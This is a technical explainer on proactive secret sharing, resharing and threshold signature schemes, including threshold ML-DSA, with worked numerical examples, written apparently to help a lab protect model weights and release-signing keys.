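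Even with the extra holders, it isn't safe to count an intruder who is present during a refresh in only one period, because each machine must keep its old share until it has added the refresh values. Suppose an intruder in a 4-of-6 scheme controls holders 1 and 2 until the refresh begins, then moves to holders 3 and 4 before they erase their old shares. The intruder can read four old shares, which are enough to reconstruct the key. Anyone running such a system should count the intruder in the periods both before and after the refresh, whichever conditions the scheme meets.

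An information-theoretic scheme also needs channels with information-theoretic privacy, which ordinary encrypted network connections don't provide. An attacker who recorded the refresh messages and broke the encryption years later could work out all the refresh polynomials and combine shares stolen in different periods, provided he had stolen enough of them. Pedersen's commitments with ordinary encryption carry the same risk but need fewer holders, so they seem more practical for a wrapping key.

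*On Proactive Verifiable Secret Sharing Schemes* (Nikov, Nikova and Preneel, 2007) extended the repaired protocols to access rules more general than a threshold. The two papers also tried a refresh in which, instead of sharing zeros, each holder splits its own share among the others, and they combine the pieces into new shares. In the simplest information-theoretic version, anyone with a holder's old polynomial can compute the number that holder will contribute after the refresh, because no new randomness goes into it. A second version adds randomness but publishes enough information to cancel it. In 2005, Nikov and Nikova knew of no secure information-theoretic scheme of this kind. With computational assumptions, however, they found that splitting the shares again requires only n ≥ 2t − 1 holders, the same as the 1995 protocol, and that the pieces can go to a different set of holders.

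## Changing the holders and refreshing over an unreliable network

A refresh gives new shares to the same machines under the same threshold. A lab that protects a set of weights for years will retire some of those machines, open and close sites, and perhaps decide that a threshold of three is too low. It then needs resharing, which distributes the same secret among new holders or under a new threshold. It also needs resharing after it cleans a machine that an intruder has controlled. *Mobile Proactive Secret Sharing* (Schultz, 2007) treats the cleaned machine as a new holder, because the intruder may know the private keys that identified the old one on the network.

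### Splitting the shares again

Suppose a t-of-n group hands its secret to a group with threshold t′. At least t old holders take part. Each of them treats its share f(i) as a secret of its own, draws a random polynomial rᵢ of degree t′ − 1 with rᵢ(0) = f(i), and privately sends the piece rᵢ(j) to each new holder j. If old holders 1 to t take part, new holder j computes its share as

f′(j) = λ₁r₁(j) + λ₂r₂(j) + … + λₜrₜ(j).

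The λᵢ are the old group's recovery multipliers, or Lagrange coefficients. At x = 0 the sum becomes λ₁f(1) + … + λₜf(t), which is the secret. The new holders therefore have shares of the same secret without anyone having assembled it.

After the refresh in the previous section, the 3-of-5 group had the shares 1, 87, 98, 34 and 97. To move to 4-of-7, holders 1, 2 and 3 each draw a cubic polynomial that starts with their own share:

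| | Polynomial | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 | New 6 | New 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From old holder 1 | 1 + 20x + 5x² + 33x³ | 59 | 22 | 88 | 51 | 8 | 56 | 90 |
| From old holder 2 | 87 + 14x + 60x² + 8x³ | 68 | 15 | 77 | 100 | 31 | 19 | 11 |
| From old holder 3 | 98 + 71x + 9x² + 50x³ | 26 | 70 | 25 | 90 | 60 | 33 | 6 |
| New share | 42 + 89x + 46x² + 24x³ | 100 | 91 | 58 | 44 | 92 | 43 | 41 |

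New holder 1 computes 3·59 − 3·68 + 26 = −1, which is 100 modulo 101. Any four new holders can now recover the key. For holders 1 to 4, the multipliers are 4, −6, 4 and −1, so the key is 4·100 − 6·91 + 4·58 − 44 = 42. The transfer took 21 short private messages.

An intruder who has broken into old holders 1 and 2 and new holders 1, 2 and 3 still learns nothing about the secret. He sees the pieces 26, 70 and 25 from old holder 3, but three values of a cubic are consistent with every possible constant term, so he can't work out old holder 3's share.

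To replace one retired machine, the old holders keep the threshold at three, draw random quadratics, and send the pieces to the four remaining machines and the newcomer. After this resharing, the retired machine's share, 97, no longer combines with anything the current holders have. Shamir's way of adding a holder, which is to compute one more point on the existing curve, would leave the retired machine with a working share.

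An old share still combines with the other old shares. The numbers 1, 87 and 98 still give 42 after the transfer. Until the old holders erase their shares, the key is protected by a 3-of-5 scheme and a 4-of-7 scheme at once, and a thief can attack whichever is weaker. The old holders must also erase the polynomials they drew, because each one has an old share as its constant term. A lab that raises its threshold after a security scare gains nothing if three old shares survive on backup tapes.

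### False pieces and intruders in both groups

Schultz credits Desmedt and Jajodia with the first scheme for changing the holders, in 1997. The new holders had no way to check the pieces they received, and the scheme didn't specify how they should choose among old holders when some were faulty or messages went missing. It was safe only against an intruder who reads data but sends none.

*Verifiable Secret Redistribution* (Wong and Wing, 2001) added Feldman's commitments so that new holders could test each piece against the polynomial it came from. It also showed that valid pieces are necessary but not sufficient. In the example, old holder 1 could have chosen a valid cubic with the constant term 2 instead of 1. Every piece would pass the test, but the new group would hold shares of 45. The new holders must therefore also check that the constant terms are consistent with the original secret.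 *Verifiable Secret Redistribution for Threshold Sharing Schemes* (2002) presents a protocol that lets the new holders verify their final shares. *Verifiable Secret Redistribution for Archive Systems* (Wong, Wang and Wing, 2002) applied the idea to archives whose keepers change over time, which would otherwise have to reconstruct the stored data at every change.

Schultz objects that in this protocol the new holders can detect a bad transfer but can't tell which old holder caused it, so they have to start again with a different set of old holders. If two holders in a 3-of-5 group lie, only one of the ten possible sets of three is honest, and a lab could easily try all ten. In a 16-of-31 group with fifteen liars, only one set in 300,540,195 is honest. The public list of g raised to each holder's share, which Herzberg and colleagues already used for refreshes, makes the search unnecessary because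 a false constant term doesn't match the liar's entry in the list.

The 2002 protocol also assumes that every new holder is honest. *An extended verifiable secret redistribution protocol for archival systems* (Gupta and Gopinath, 2006) therefore extends it to more realistic conditions. New machines are connected to a network during the transfer, so an intruder may control up to t − 1 machines in each of the old and new groups at once.

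That possibility rules out a simple adaptation of the 1995 refresh. Suppose each old holder refreshed its share and passed the result to a successor with the same number. An intruder in old holders 1 and 2 and new holders 3 and 4 would then know four shares from the same 3-of-5 scheme.

Schultz's protocol, MPSS, prevents this by combining the refresh with the method for restoring a lost share. If δ is the refresh polynomial, old holder i sends new holder k the value f(i) + δ(i) + ρₖ(i), where ρₖ is a random mask that is zero at x = k. The new holder fits a polynomial to the values it receives and evaluates it at x = k, the only point where the mask is zero, to get its share. Old and new holders need different numbers, because an old holder numbered 6 would otherwise receive δ(6) without a mask and could compute the share meant for new holder 6.

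All this masking requires holders to send a lot of data. When nothing goes wrong, the total traffic in MPSS grows with the fourth power of the number of holders, so doubling the group multiplies the traffic by sixteen. In *CHURP*, Maram, Zhang and colleagues (2019) reduced this growth to the square of the number, so doubling the group quadruples the traffic. In their experiments with large committees, their protocol sent at least 1,000 times less data between holders than MPSS.

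CHURP protects the key during a handover by temporarily raising the threshold. It hides the key at B(0, 0) in a polynomial B(x, y) that has degree t − 1 in x and 2t − 2 in y. Between handovers, t shares recover the key. During a handover, the holders switch to the other variable, where recovery takes 2t − 1 shares, one more than an intruder gets by controlling t − 1 machines in each of the old and new groups. They switch back afterward. In a 3-of-5 group the temporary threshold is five, so every holder has to be present. If a machine cheats or a message is late, the protocol falls back on a slower method that posts everything to a blockchain, a public log from which messages can't disappear.

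CHURP saves more traffic by using commitments whose size doesn't grow with the threshold. These commitments depend on an honestly performed setup and on a mathematical assumption less established than the hardness of the discrete logarithm problem. Maram and colleagues included checks that keep the key safe if either the setup or the assumption fails, provided that fewer than a third of the holders are corrupt. Oasis, a blockchain platform, has proposed adding CHURP to the machines that manage its keys. Under its existing design, a break-in at a single key manager would reveal past secrets.

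### When messages arrive late

The 1995 protocol relies on a common clock and treats a holder that misses a deadline as faulty. In an asynchronous network, where a message can take any length of time, a missing reply doesn't show that a holder is faulty. An intruder who controls holders 1 and 2 of five could falsely accuse holder 4 and delay its reply until the others expel it. Only two honest holders would remain, too few to use the key.

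Delays leave holders in different periods. If an intruder cuts off holder 5 while the others refresh, holder 5 has no new share and so can't erase its old one, which stays exposed for as long as the intruder keeps the connection down. The period number on each message lets the holders reject a refresh value that arrives a week late, but a holder that missed the refresh still needs the others to restore its share.

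Schultz describes an attack that gets a share out of a disconnected machine without breaking into it. In a 3-of-7 group, the intruder steals the shares of holders 1 and 2 and blocks holder 7's connection. The remaining holders complete a transfer and erase their old shares. The intruder then breaks into holders 3 and 4, which have no old shares left to steal but can still sign messages as if the old period were still running. When he reconnects holder 7, the four corrupt machines run a second transfer with it, using masks that he knows. Holder 7 sends out its masked share, and he subtracts the masks to get his third old share.

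The remedy is a forward-secure signature. The signer changes its private key each period and erases the old one, so a later intruder can't sign for an earlier period. The fresh communication keys in the 1995 protocol have the same effect if the holders erase the old private keys.

Late messages also raise the number of holders required. If up to t − 1 of them are corrupt, the group can wait for only n − (t − 1) replies, since the corrupt ones may never answer. But the missing replies may belong to honest machines that are merely slow, in which case t − 1 of the replies that did arrive are corrupt. This leaves n − 2(t − 1) honest replies, and the group needs t of them, so

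n ≥ 3t − 2.

With b = t − 1 corrupt holders, an asynchronous refresh needs n ≥ 3b + 1 holders. A threshold of three therefore takes seven machines, where five were enough before, and a threshold of four takes ten. Schultz notes that no protocol can work with fewer if it needs the holders to agree on something over an asynchronous network.

Cachin, Kursawe, Lysyanskaya and Strobl designed the first efficient asynchronous refresh in 2002, according to Schultz. Each holder splits its share among the same group, and the holders agree on which splits to combine. They use two-variable polynomials, whose overlapping values let a holder that received nothing rebuild its share from the other holders' values. The holders send a lot of data even when all of them are honest, and the group can't change.

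APSS, which Zhou and colleagues published in 2005, does allow new holders, but in effect it goes back to Shamir's cabinet with 462 locks. For every possible set of t holders, it splits the key separately into t strings that give the key when combined bit by bit. Each holder has one string for every set it belongs to, and the traffic for a refresh grows with roughly the square of that number. Schultz reports measurements from a 2004 implementation:

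| Scheme | Sets of t holders | Strings per holder | Total traffic per refresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-4 | 6 | 3 | 47 kB |
| 3-of-7 | 35 | 15 | 3.4 MB |
| 4-of-10 | 210 | 84 | 220 MB |

Schultz considered this impractical because he expected reliable systems to need a threshold of at least seven, which means 19 holders and 50,388 sets. For a daily refresh among ten machines on a modern network, 220 MB would be a minor inconvenience at most.

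APSS and MPSS both use a coordinator to collect the holders' contributions, and the coordinator may be corrupt. APSS runs t copies of the refresh at once under different coordinators, at least one of which must be honest. MPSS uses one coordinator at a time and replaces it if it takes too long, which reduces traffic but requires guessing how long to wait. No asynchronous protocol can guarantee both that it never goes wrong and that it always finishes. As long as corruption stays within its limits, MPSS never exposes or changes the key, but it may not finish if an intruder can keep increasing the delays exponentially.

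Raising the threshold is harder in this setting, because a new MPSS holder needs t′ correct values from old holders and can count on only t. If the old holders erase their shares right after sending these values, the new group may not have enough to recover the key. If they wait for a confirmation that never comes, they may keep the old shares forever. Schultz's simpler solution uses a temporary group. To move from 3-of-7 to 4-of-10, the holders first reshare to eight machines with a threshold of three, which guarantees enough correct values for the second step. Lowering the threshold is much easier. The 4-of-10 group can give every holder the same extra share, and any three holders can then use the key.

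In *Long Live The Honey Badger*, Yurek, Xiang and colleagues found that existing protocols for changing groups of holders still handled faults poorly, and designed an asynchronous protocol to cope with those faults.

### Surviving a corrupt majority

A lab that worries more about theft than about losing a key might choose a threshold so high that the honest holders can't always reach it by themselves. In a 4-of-5 group, a thief with three shares learns nothing, but an accident that wipes two machines destroys the key.

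*Brief Announcement* (Dolev, ElDefrawy and colleagues, 2016) presented proactive sharing for a dishonest majority, and *Communication-Efficient Proactive Secret Sharing for Dynamic Groups with Dishonest Majorities* (Eldefrawy, Lepoint and Leroux, 2019) did so for groups whose members change. Eldefrawy and colleagues cite shared keys that sign cryptocurrency transactions as one reason for the growing interest in proactive schemes. Without an honest majority, a saboteur can make a refresh fail. If the holders respond by keeping their old shares, a thief has longer to collect them. A lab using such a scheme would therefore have to investigate a failed refresh as a possible break-in.

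### What five to ten known holders need

A lab with five to ten holders knows every machine and the people who run it. If a holder stops responding, someone can phone the site to find out why, which protocols for anonymous machines on the internet can't assume. For such a lab, the 1995 refresh and a resharing with verified pieces should be enough. With 32-byte commitments and encrypted values of about 100 bytes, ten holders with a threshold of five would exchange only about 100 kilobytes per refresh. CHURP's lower traffic matters for much larger committees, and a signed log that all the holders can read would replace the blockchain.

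The lab should change the 1995 protocol's rule of automatically expelling holders that miss a deadline. A safer refresh would pause, with every machine keeping both its old and new shares until all have confirmed the new ones. An intruder who breaks into a machine during the pause gets both shares, so the staff should keep it short. A holder that loses its connection should lock its share and wait for a person. If holders erased their shares automatically, a network failure at every site could destroy a wrapping key.

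The refresh schedule can allow for ordinary delays. Schultz gives the example of a user who trusts a group of machines for 24 hours and starts a new period every 12 hours, which leaves 12 hours for a slow transfer to finish.

An asynchronous protocol is worthwhile if the lab's holders are at distant sites or outside organisations, and refreshes must run unattended while an attacker disrupts the network. The lab should then plan for seven or ten machines. With only five, the bound allows a threshold of two, so a thief would need one share fewer than in an ordinary 3-of-5 scheme. The lab could keep the threshold at three, but under the same bound the group could tolerate only one corrupt holder, and a second could stop it from refreshing.

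## Signing without ever assembling the key

Refreshing and resharing protect a key in storage, but Shamir's cheque-signing device reassembled the key every time it signed. A threshold signature scheme signs without reassembling the key. Each holder uses its share to compute a piece of the signature, and the pieces combine into one ordinary signature that anyone can check with the usual public key. If the holders also create the key jointly, no machine ever holds the whole key.

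### Creating a key that nobody has seen

The simplest way to set up a shared key is for a dealer to generate it, split it and erase it. But the dealer's machine briefly holds the whole key, and if malware copies it then, refreshing the shares later doesn't help. The lab would have to rotate the key, which means replacing it with a new one.

In distributed key generation, the holders create the key together. They follow the same steps as in a refresh, except that the constant terms of their polynomials are random instead of zero and need commitments too. Suppose the five holders in the 3-of-5 example draw the constant terms 11, 70, 25, 88 and 50. The private key is their sum, 244, which is 42 modulo 101. Nobody computes this sum. Each holder adds up only the five values meant for it, and the total is its share.

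The public key is the product of the commitments to the constant terms, modulo q. With g = 8 and q = 607, as before, these commitments are 193, 7, 155, 335 and 352, so the public key is 201, which equals 8⁴² modulo 607.

The holder that publishes last can influence the public key. It sees the other four commitments, tries several polynomials of its own, and publishes one that gives the public key a property it wants, such as being even. This doesn't tell it the private key, but it undermines security proofs that assume a uniformly random key. The holders can prevent this by first sharing their polynomials under Pedersen's commitments, which reveal nothing about the constant terms. They publish Feldman's commitments only after they have agreed on whose contributions count.

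A dealer still makes sense when a lab wants to keep a public key that other people's devices already trust. A lab that can get a new certificate, as OpenAI did twice in 2026, has little reason to use a dealer.

### FROST, round by round

Schnorr signatures are the easiest type to follow. To sign a message m with private key s, the signer draws a random number r, called a nonce because the signer must use it only once, and computes R = gʳ. Hashing R, the public key Y and the message gives a number c, the challenge. The signer then computes

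z = r + c·s  (mod p)

and publishes R and z as the signature. The verifier computes c in the same way and checks that gᶻ = R·Yᶜ. This holds because both sides equal g raised to r + c·s. The random r hides c·s, so z by itself reveals nothing about the key.

The Schnorr signing formula only adds secrets together and multiplies them by public numbers, and holders can do both with their shares. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies how. It is RFC 9591, from the Internet Research Task Force, which publishes research and does not set standards. FROST can produce signatures that pass the ordinary checks for Ed25519 and Ed448, two standard signature types based on Schnorr's.

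A coordinator chooses the signers, passes messages between them and adds up their responses. It holds no secrets, and the security proof covers an attacker who controls both the coordinator and t − 1 holders.

In round one, each signer i draws two nonces, dᵢ and eᵢ, and sends the coordinator the commitments Dᵢ = g^dᵢ and Eᵢ = g^eᵢ. The signer makes each nonce by hashing 32 fresh random bytes together with its key share, in case its random number generator is predictable. The signers don't need to know the message for this round, so they can do it in advance.

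In round two, the coordinator sends every signer the message and the full list of commitments. Each signer checks that its own commitments are on the list and computes

ρᵢ = H₁(Y, m, list of commitments, i)

R = the product of Dᵢ · Eᵢ^ρᵢ over all signers

c = H₂(R, Y, m)

zᵢ = dᵢ + eᵢ·ρᵢ + λᵢ·sᵢ·c  (mod p)

where H₁ and H₂ are hash functions, sᵢ is the signer's share and λᵢ is its recovery multiplier. The number ρᵢ is its binding factor. The signer sends zᵢ to the coordinator and deletes its nonces.

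Suppose holders 3, 4 and 5 sign with their refreshed shares, 98, 34 and 97. Their multipliers are 10, −15 and 6. Say the hash functions give the binding factors below and a challenge of 9.

| Holder | d, e | D, E | ρ | d + e·ρ | λ·s·c | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20, 33 | 288, 356 | 5 | 84 | 33 | 16 |
| 4 | 71, 8 | 56, 343 | 40 | 88 | 56 | 43 |
| 5 | 15, 64 | 214, 311 | 12 | 76 | 87 | 62 |
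| Sum | | | | 46 | 75 | 20 |

The coordinator adds up the last column and gets z = 20. Everyone can use the commitments to compute R = 204, which is 8⁴⁶ modulo 607. A verifier who knows only the public key 201 checks that 8²⁰ and 204·201⁹ both equal 288 modulo 607. The signature is valid because the weighted shares add up to the key, so the sum of the zᵢ is 46 + 9·42. A single signer with key 42 and nonce 46 would have computed the same value, but no one in the group had to know either number.

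The binding factors prevent a forgery that worked against earlier threshold versions of Schnorr. If each signer had only the nonce dᵢ, a corrupt signer could open many signing sessions at once, wait for the honest signers' commitments in all of them, and then choose its own so that the challenges in those sessions added up to the challenge for a message nobody had approved. The honest signers' answers would then add up to a signature on that message. In FROST, the binding factor ρᵢ depends on the message and on every commitment in the list. If the corrupt signer changes one commitment, every honest signer's combined nonce dᵢ + eᵢ·ρᵢ changes too, so answers from different sessions can no longer be combined into a forgery.

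Reusing a nonce can expose the secret it was meant to hide. Suppose a single Schnorr signer with key 42 uses the nonce 46 for two messages whose challenges are 9 and 50. The values of z are 20 and 25. Subtracting the first from the second cancels the nonce and leaves 5 = 41·s, so s = 5/41, which is 42 modulo 101. A FROST signer has two nonces, dᵢ and eᵢ, so an attacker needs three equations to solve for them and the share sᵢ. If holder 4 used the nonces 71 and 8 in three sessions, with binding factors 40, 7 and 22 and challenges 9, 50 and 31, it would send 43, 79 and 92, and 34 is the only share that fits all three.

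For this reason FROST signers can't derive their nonces from the message by a fixed rule, as ordinary Ed25519 signers do. An attacker in the group could request the same message several times, changing their own commitments each time, and an honest signer would repeat its nonces under different challenges. An operator could cause the same failure by restoring a holder from a disk snapshot that contains used nonces, so prepared nonces should stay out of snapshots and backups.

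If the finished signature fails its check, the coordinator can test each answer separately against the signer's verification value, g^sᵢ. For holder 4, this value is 8³⁴ = 420. Holder 4's part of R is 335, and the product of its multiplier and the challenge is −135, or 67 modulo 101. The answer 43 passes because 8⁴³ = 394 and 335·420⁶⁷ = 394. If a holder's answer fails, the coordinator can leave that holder out of the next attempt.

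A single false or missing answer spoils an attempt, though, and FROST cannot tell a slow signer from one that refuses to answer. A separate protocol, ROAST, can run on top of FROST to ensure that honest signers eventually finish. Connolly and colleagues also recommend that signers check what they sign, since a hijacked build system could send them a malicious file.

### Sharing RSA, BLS and ECDSA keys

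RSA signatures need only one round and have no nonces to protect. A signer with private exponent d signs a hashed message x by computing xᵈ modulo a large number N, the product of two secret primes. To sign with shares, each holder raises x to the power of its share. Anyone can then combine the results by raising each one to its recovery multiplier and multiplying them together.

However, the multipliers can be fractions. For holders 1, 2 and 4, they are 8/3, −2 and 1/3. In the earlier examples, dividing by 3 was easy because everyone knew the prime modulus, 101. With RSA, the holders would have to divide modulo a number that must stay secret, since anyone who knows it can compute d. They can avoid this by multiplying all the multipliers by n!, which is 120 for five holders and turns every fraction into a whole number. The combined result is then y = x^(120·d) instead of xᵈ. The public exponent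 e, usually 65,537, has no factor in common with 120, so there are whole numbers a and b with 120a + eb = 1, and yᵃ·xᵇ is the ordinary signature.

Generating an RSA key jointly is much harder than generating a Schnorr key jointly, because the holders must find two large primes and multiply them without any holder learning either prime. A dealer is therefore a more natural choice for RSA.

BLS signatures, named after Boneh, Lynn and Shacham, are the best suited to threshold signing. The signer maps the message to a point on a special elliptic curve and raises it to the power s. Partial signatures combine as in RSA, but the modulus is a public prime, so the fractions cause no problems and the holders can generate the key jointly. Each holder sends one short message per signature. However, verifiers need software for pairings, an operation on such curves that ordinary signature checks don't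 use.

ECDSA is common but awkward to compute from shares. Its signature contains the value k⁻¹·(h + r·s), where k is a secret nonce, h is the hashed message, r is a public number computed from k, and s is the signing key. The holders must invert one shared secret and multiply the result by another. Multiplying two shares of parabolas gives a share of a curve of degree 4, which takes five holders to recover instead of three. To sign with only three, the holders have to multiply their secrets in pairs, using encryption or similar techniques that hide the inputs. They can invert k by creating another shared random number a, publishing the product a·k, inverting it publicly and multiplying the result by a. This used to take several more rounds than FROST, but *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (Kao, 2026) cites a 2025 protocol by Lyu and colleagues that needs only two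 rounds.

| Signature | Rounds | What each signer sends | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schnorr (FROST) | 2, or 1 with prepared nonces | 96 bytes for Ed25519 | Never repeating a nonce |
| RSA | 1 | A number as long as the signature | Generating the key without a dealer |
| BLS | 1 | A point as long as the signature | Getting verifiers to support it |
| ECDSA | 2 or more | Hidden products for each other signer | Multiplying and inverting secrets |

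When holders are far apart, the number of rounds affects signing time more than the size of the messages does. If a message and its reply take 150 milliseconds, the two rounds of FROST take about 0.3 seconds, which is negligible for a lab that signs a few releases a day. The choice of signing scheme usually depends on which signature types the release platforms accept.

### Why ML-DSA resists sharing

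Someone with a large quantum computer could forge all four types of signature. The main replacement is ML-DSA, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standardised in 2024 as FIPS 204. Its security relies on problems about short vectors (lists of small numbers). No one knows how to solve these problems quickly, even with a quantum computer.

In ML-DSA-65, the middle of ML-DSA's three strength levels, the private key consists of two vectors, s₁ and s₂, with entries between −4 and 4. The public key is essentially t = A·s₁ + s₂, where A is a public matrix and all arithmetic is modulo 8,380,417. If s₂ were not added, anyone could find s₁ by solving a system of linear equations.

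Signing resembles Schnorr's method. The signer draws a nonce vector y of 1,280 numbers between roughly −524,000 and 524,000 and computes w = A·y. It hashes the high-order digits of w with the message to get a challenge c, then computes z = y + c·s₁. The product c·s₁ shifts each entry of y by at most 196.

Because y has a limited range, z can reveal the shift. Suppose y is a whole number from −10 to 10 and the secret shift is between −2 and 2. If z is 12, the shift must be 2. The signer therefore discards any z outside the range −8 to 8 and starts again with a new y. Every z inside that range is equally likely whatever the shift is, so a z that the signer keeps reveals nothing about the shift.

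ML-DSA applies this rule to all 1,280 entries of z at once. It also rejects an attempt if the low-order digits of w − c·s₂ come too close to a rounding boundary. An attempt passes the first test about 62% of the time and the second about 32% of the time, so a signer needs about five attempts on average. A single signer can keep the failed attempts private.

A group has to add up its pieces to find out whether z passes, but the holders can't reveal z until they know it is acceptable, as *Efficient Threshold ML-DSA* (Celi, del Pino and colleagues) explains. The second test also requires the group to compute with s₂, which no holder knows.

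Shamir's shares are also a problem because they can be large. A share of a number between −4 and 4 can be anything up to 8,380,416, and a multiplier of 1/3 becomes 5,586,945. A nonce of at most 524,000 can't hide a product of numbers that large, and larger nonces would make the signature too big for an ordinary verifier to accept.

### Threshold ML-DSA in 2025 and 2026

The direct solution is to run the tests inside a general protocol for secure joint computation, which reveals only whether an attempt passed. *Quorus* (Bienstock, de Castro and colleagues, 2025) does this for any number of holders, provided that a majority are honest. It takes many rounds. Celi and colleagues give averages of 23 rounds with 1.5 MB of data per holder, or 79 with 0.7 MB, plus a preparation phase. Kao's figure of 16 to 29 rounds probably differs because the Quorus team has since revised the protocol. Trilithium,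 a scheme for two holders, needs a trusted party to give them 234 MB of specially prepared random data.

Mithril, the scheme of Celi and colleagues, keeps the shares small by using the idea behind Shamir's cabinet of locks. In a 3-of-5 group, each of the ten possible sets of three holders has its own small secret, and every member of the set has a copy. The private key is the sum of all ten secrets. Each holder has six of them, and any two holders together lack only the one that belongs to the other three. When three holders sign, they divide the ten secrets among themselves so that no one uses more than four.

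Each signer then produces a small ML-DSA-like signature and runs a rejection test on it locally, so it never sends a piece that could leak information about its key share. The sum of the pieces must still meet ML-DSA's size limits. If it doesn't, the signers try again, and the failure is harmless because every piece was already safe to publish. To make success more likely, the signers draw their nonces from a high-dimensional ball instead of a cube and run several attempts in parallel.

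Each attempt takes three rounds. Signers publish a hash of their commitments, then reveal the commitments, then send their answers. The hash stops a corrupt signer from choosing its commitment after seeing the others'. Each holder sends an average of 21 kB to 1.05 MB per signature, depending on the threshold. Celi, Delerue and colleagues (2026) report signing in under 20 milliseconds on a local network and under a second between continents. Mithril doesn't need an honest majority, and the holders can generate a key jointly or share an existing one.

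Its main limit is group size. The published parameters stop at six holders because the number of secrets grows quickly as holders are added. A 5-of-9 group would need 126 secrets, and a 10-of-19 group would need 92,378. Six holders are enough for a 3-of-5 release-signing group, but not for the groups of seven or ten machines that asynchronous refreshes require.

Silence Laboratories, which sells threshold signing, has proposed an alternative to Mithril in *Pebble* (Kondi, Lapiha and colleagues, 2026). It draws nonces from a bell-shaped distribution instead of a ball. *Pebble* claims similar efficiency without some of the assumptions and heuristics in Mithril's security proof, but it also describes Mithril as efficient enough to deploy.

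Other designs try to support large groups with few rounds. Kao has the holders build each nonce as a Shamir sharing, so that the large multipliers apply only when the coordinator combines the answers. He reports 5.8 milliseconds for a 3-of-5 signature with a trusted enclave, a protected part of a processor, and about 22 milliseconds without one. He tested groups up to 32-of-45. The scheme needs a dealer, and its proven security can fall by up to 0.007 bits per signature for groups of up to 17 signers. At that rate, a guarantee of 192 bits would run out after about 27,000 signatures.

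Kao and Chang (2026) explain in *TALUS* where such losses come from. When several holders each contribute a random number to the nonce, the sum tends to fall near the middle of its range, just as two dice add up to 7 more often than to 12. Each signature then reveals a little about s₁. They prove that any scheme that reveals a summed nonce this way and keeps to the standard's format exposes an ML-DSA-65 key after about a billion (2³⁰) signatures.

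TALUS moves the test on s₂ to a preparation phase. Since c·s₂ can shift each entry of w by at most 196, the holders keep only nonces for which every entry is more than 196 away from a rounding boundary. About 32% of nonces qualify. For these nonces, the shift cannot change the rounded value, so the holders need no joint computation on s₂ to produce a signature that an ordinary verifier accepts. Signing takes one round with an enclave, or two without one if there are at least 2t − 1 holders and most are honest. On a desktop computer, the arithmetic for three signers took 1.5 milliseconds with an enclave and 4.1 without, including preparation but not network delays.

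But the rejected test also stopped signatures from revealing s₂. Without it, every TALUS signature leaks some information about that vector, so Kao and Chang require a new key after about 16,000 signing attempts. A lab that signs ten builds a day would reach this limit in four and a half years, but one that signs every internal build could reach it within weeks. Kao and Chang estimate that the best attack they know of would take about 2¹⁶⁰ steps against a key within the limit, but they can prove only 2⁵⁸ for ML-DSA-65.

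Attacks have also forced changes to the design. In July 2026, Niot, one of Mithril's designers, described two ways to recover the key from an earlier version (*Key-Recovery Attacks on TALUS*, 2026). One attack exploited the leak about s₂, and the other used commitments modelled on Feldman's. These commitments had the form A·v for a secret vector v and, unlike Feldman's, are easy to reverse by solving linear equations. Kao and Chang removed them and set the limit on signatures. In August, Jo reported another attack, on the version without an enclave (*A Key-Recovery Attack on TALUS-MPC in TALUS v4*, 2026). The design is still changing too quickly for a lab to trust it with a release key.

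| Scheme | Holders | Online rounds | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mithril | Up to 6 | 3 per attempt, 1 of which can be done in advance | At least one honest signer |
| Quorus | Any number | 16 to 29 | Honest majority |
| Trilithium | 2 | 14 per attempt | Trusted party for preparation |
| Kao | Tested up to 32-of-45 | 2 to 5 | Dealer |
| TALUS | Any number | 1 or 2 | Enclave or honest majority, and about 16,000 attempts per key |

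### NIST's call for threshold schemes

NIST has not yet recommended any of these protocols. In January 2026, it published the final version of its call for submissions, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026). The call covers threshold versions of algorithms that NIST has already specified, such as ECDSA and ML-DSA, and of others, such as BLS. Teams first submit a preview of their plans, then a full package, which NIST and the public analyse. The package must include a technical specification, open-source code, measurements and notes on patents. NIST aims to collect reference material on advanced cryptography, so a successful submission would not automatically become a standard.

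The timetable has slipped. *Threshold Call, Previews, Workshop* (2026) gave January, April and June for the previews and October for the packages. The second round of preview talks took place in July, and the third ended on 13 October. NIST lists 60 preview writeups from the three rounds and had left the package deadlines open until after the last talks. The entries include FROST and three schemes for ML-DSA, Mithril, Quorus and TALUS. The Mithril and TALUS teams said patents or pending patents may apply to their schemes, which a lab would need to check before using either.

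### Refreshing a key that signs

After the example refresh, the public key is still 201, so certificates and users' software stay the same. The holders' verification values do change. Those for holders 3, 4 and 5 go from 162, 252 and 352 to 115, 420 and 242. If the coordinator kept the old values, it would accuse honest signers of cheating. With the old value of 252 for holder 4, the check above would give 340 instead of 394.

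The holders must also delete any nonces they prepared before the refresh, even though old FROST nonces would still produce valid signatures. Suppose an intruder copied holder 4's nonces, 71 and 8, shortly before the refresh and then lost access. After the refresh, holder 4 uses them and sends the answer 43. The binding factor, challenge and multiplier are public, so the intruder can compute the combined nonce, 88, subtract it from 43 and divide by −135. The result, −45/−135 = 1/3, or 34 modulo 101, is holder 4's new share, which the intruder has obtained without breaking in again.

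The same applies to nonces for ML-DSA and to the products that ECDSA signers often compute in advance. Before a refresh, the holders should finish or cancel every open signing session and delete all prepared material. They then refresh their shares, update the verification values and prepare new nonces. Each session also needs a period number, so that old and new shares don't mix.

Researchers combined refreshes with signing soon after the 1995 protocol. *Proactive Public Key and Signature Systems* (Herzberg, Jakobsson and colleagues, 1997) covered signatures based on discrete logarithms. The earlier proof was for a secret in storage, but an attacker on a signing system also sees the public key and signatures, and may watch the holders produce them over many periods. RSA needed separate treatment because the holders don't know the modulus for their exponents. *Proactive RSA* (Frankel, Gemmell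 and colleagues, 1997) provided it.

Mithril's shares are harder to refresh than Shamir's. The holders would have to replace the ten secrets with ten others that are also small and have the same sum. They could add small random vectors that sum to zero, but the secrets would tend to grow with each refresh, and larger secrets make signing attempts fail more often. For a release key, it may be simpler to generate a new ML-DSA key at intervals and get a new certificate for it.

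### Holders that are offline during a refresh

A lab may want to keep one holder switched off in a safe, where an intruder on the network can't reach it. The other holders can still refresh and leave encrypted values for it to collect later. In the example refresh, holder 5's old share was 50. If holder 5 had been offline, the values from the other four would have added up to 10, and adding them to its old share once it was switched back on would have given it a new share of 60.

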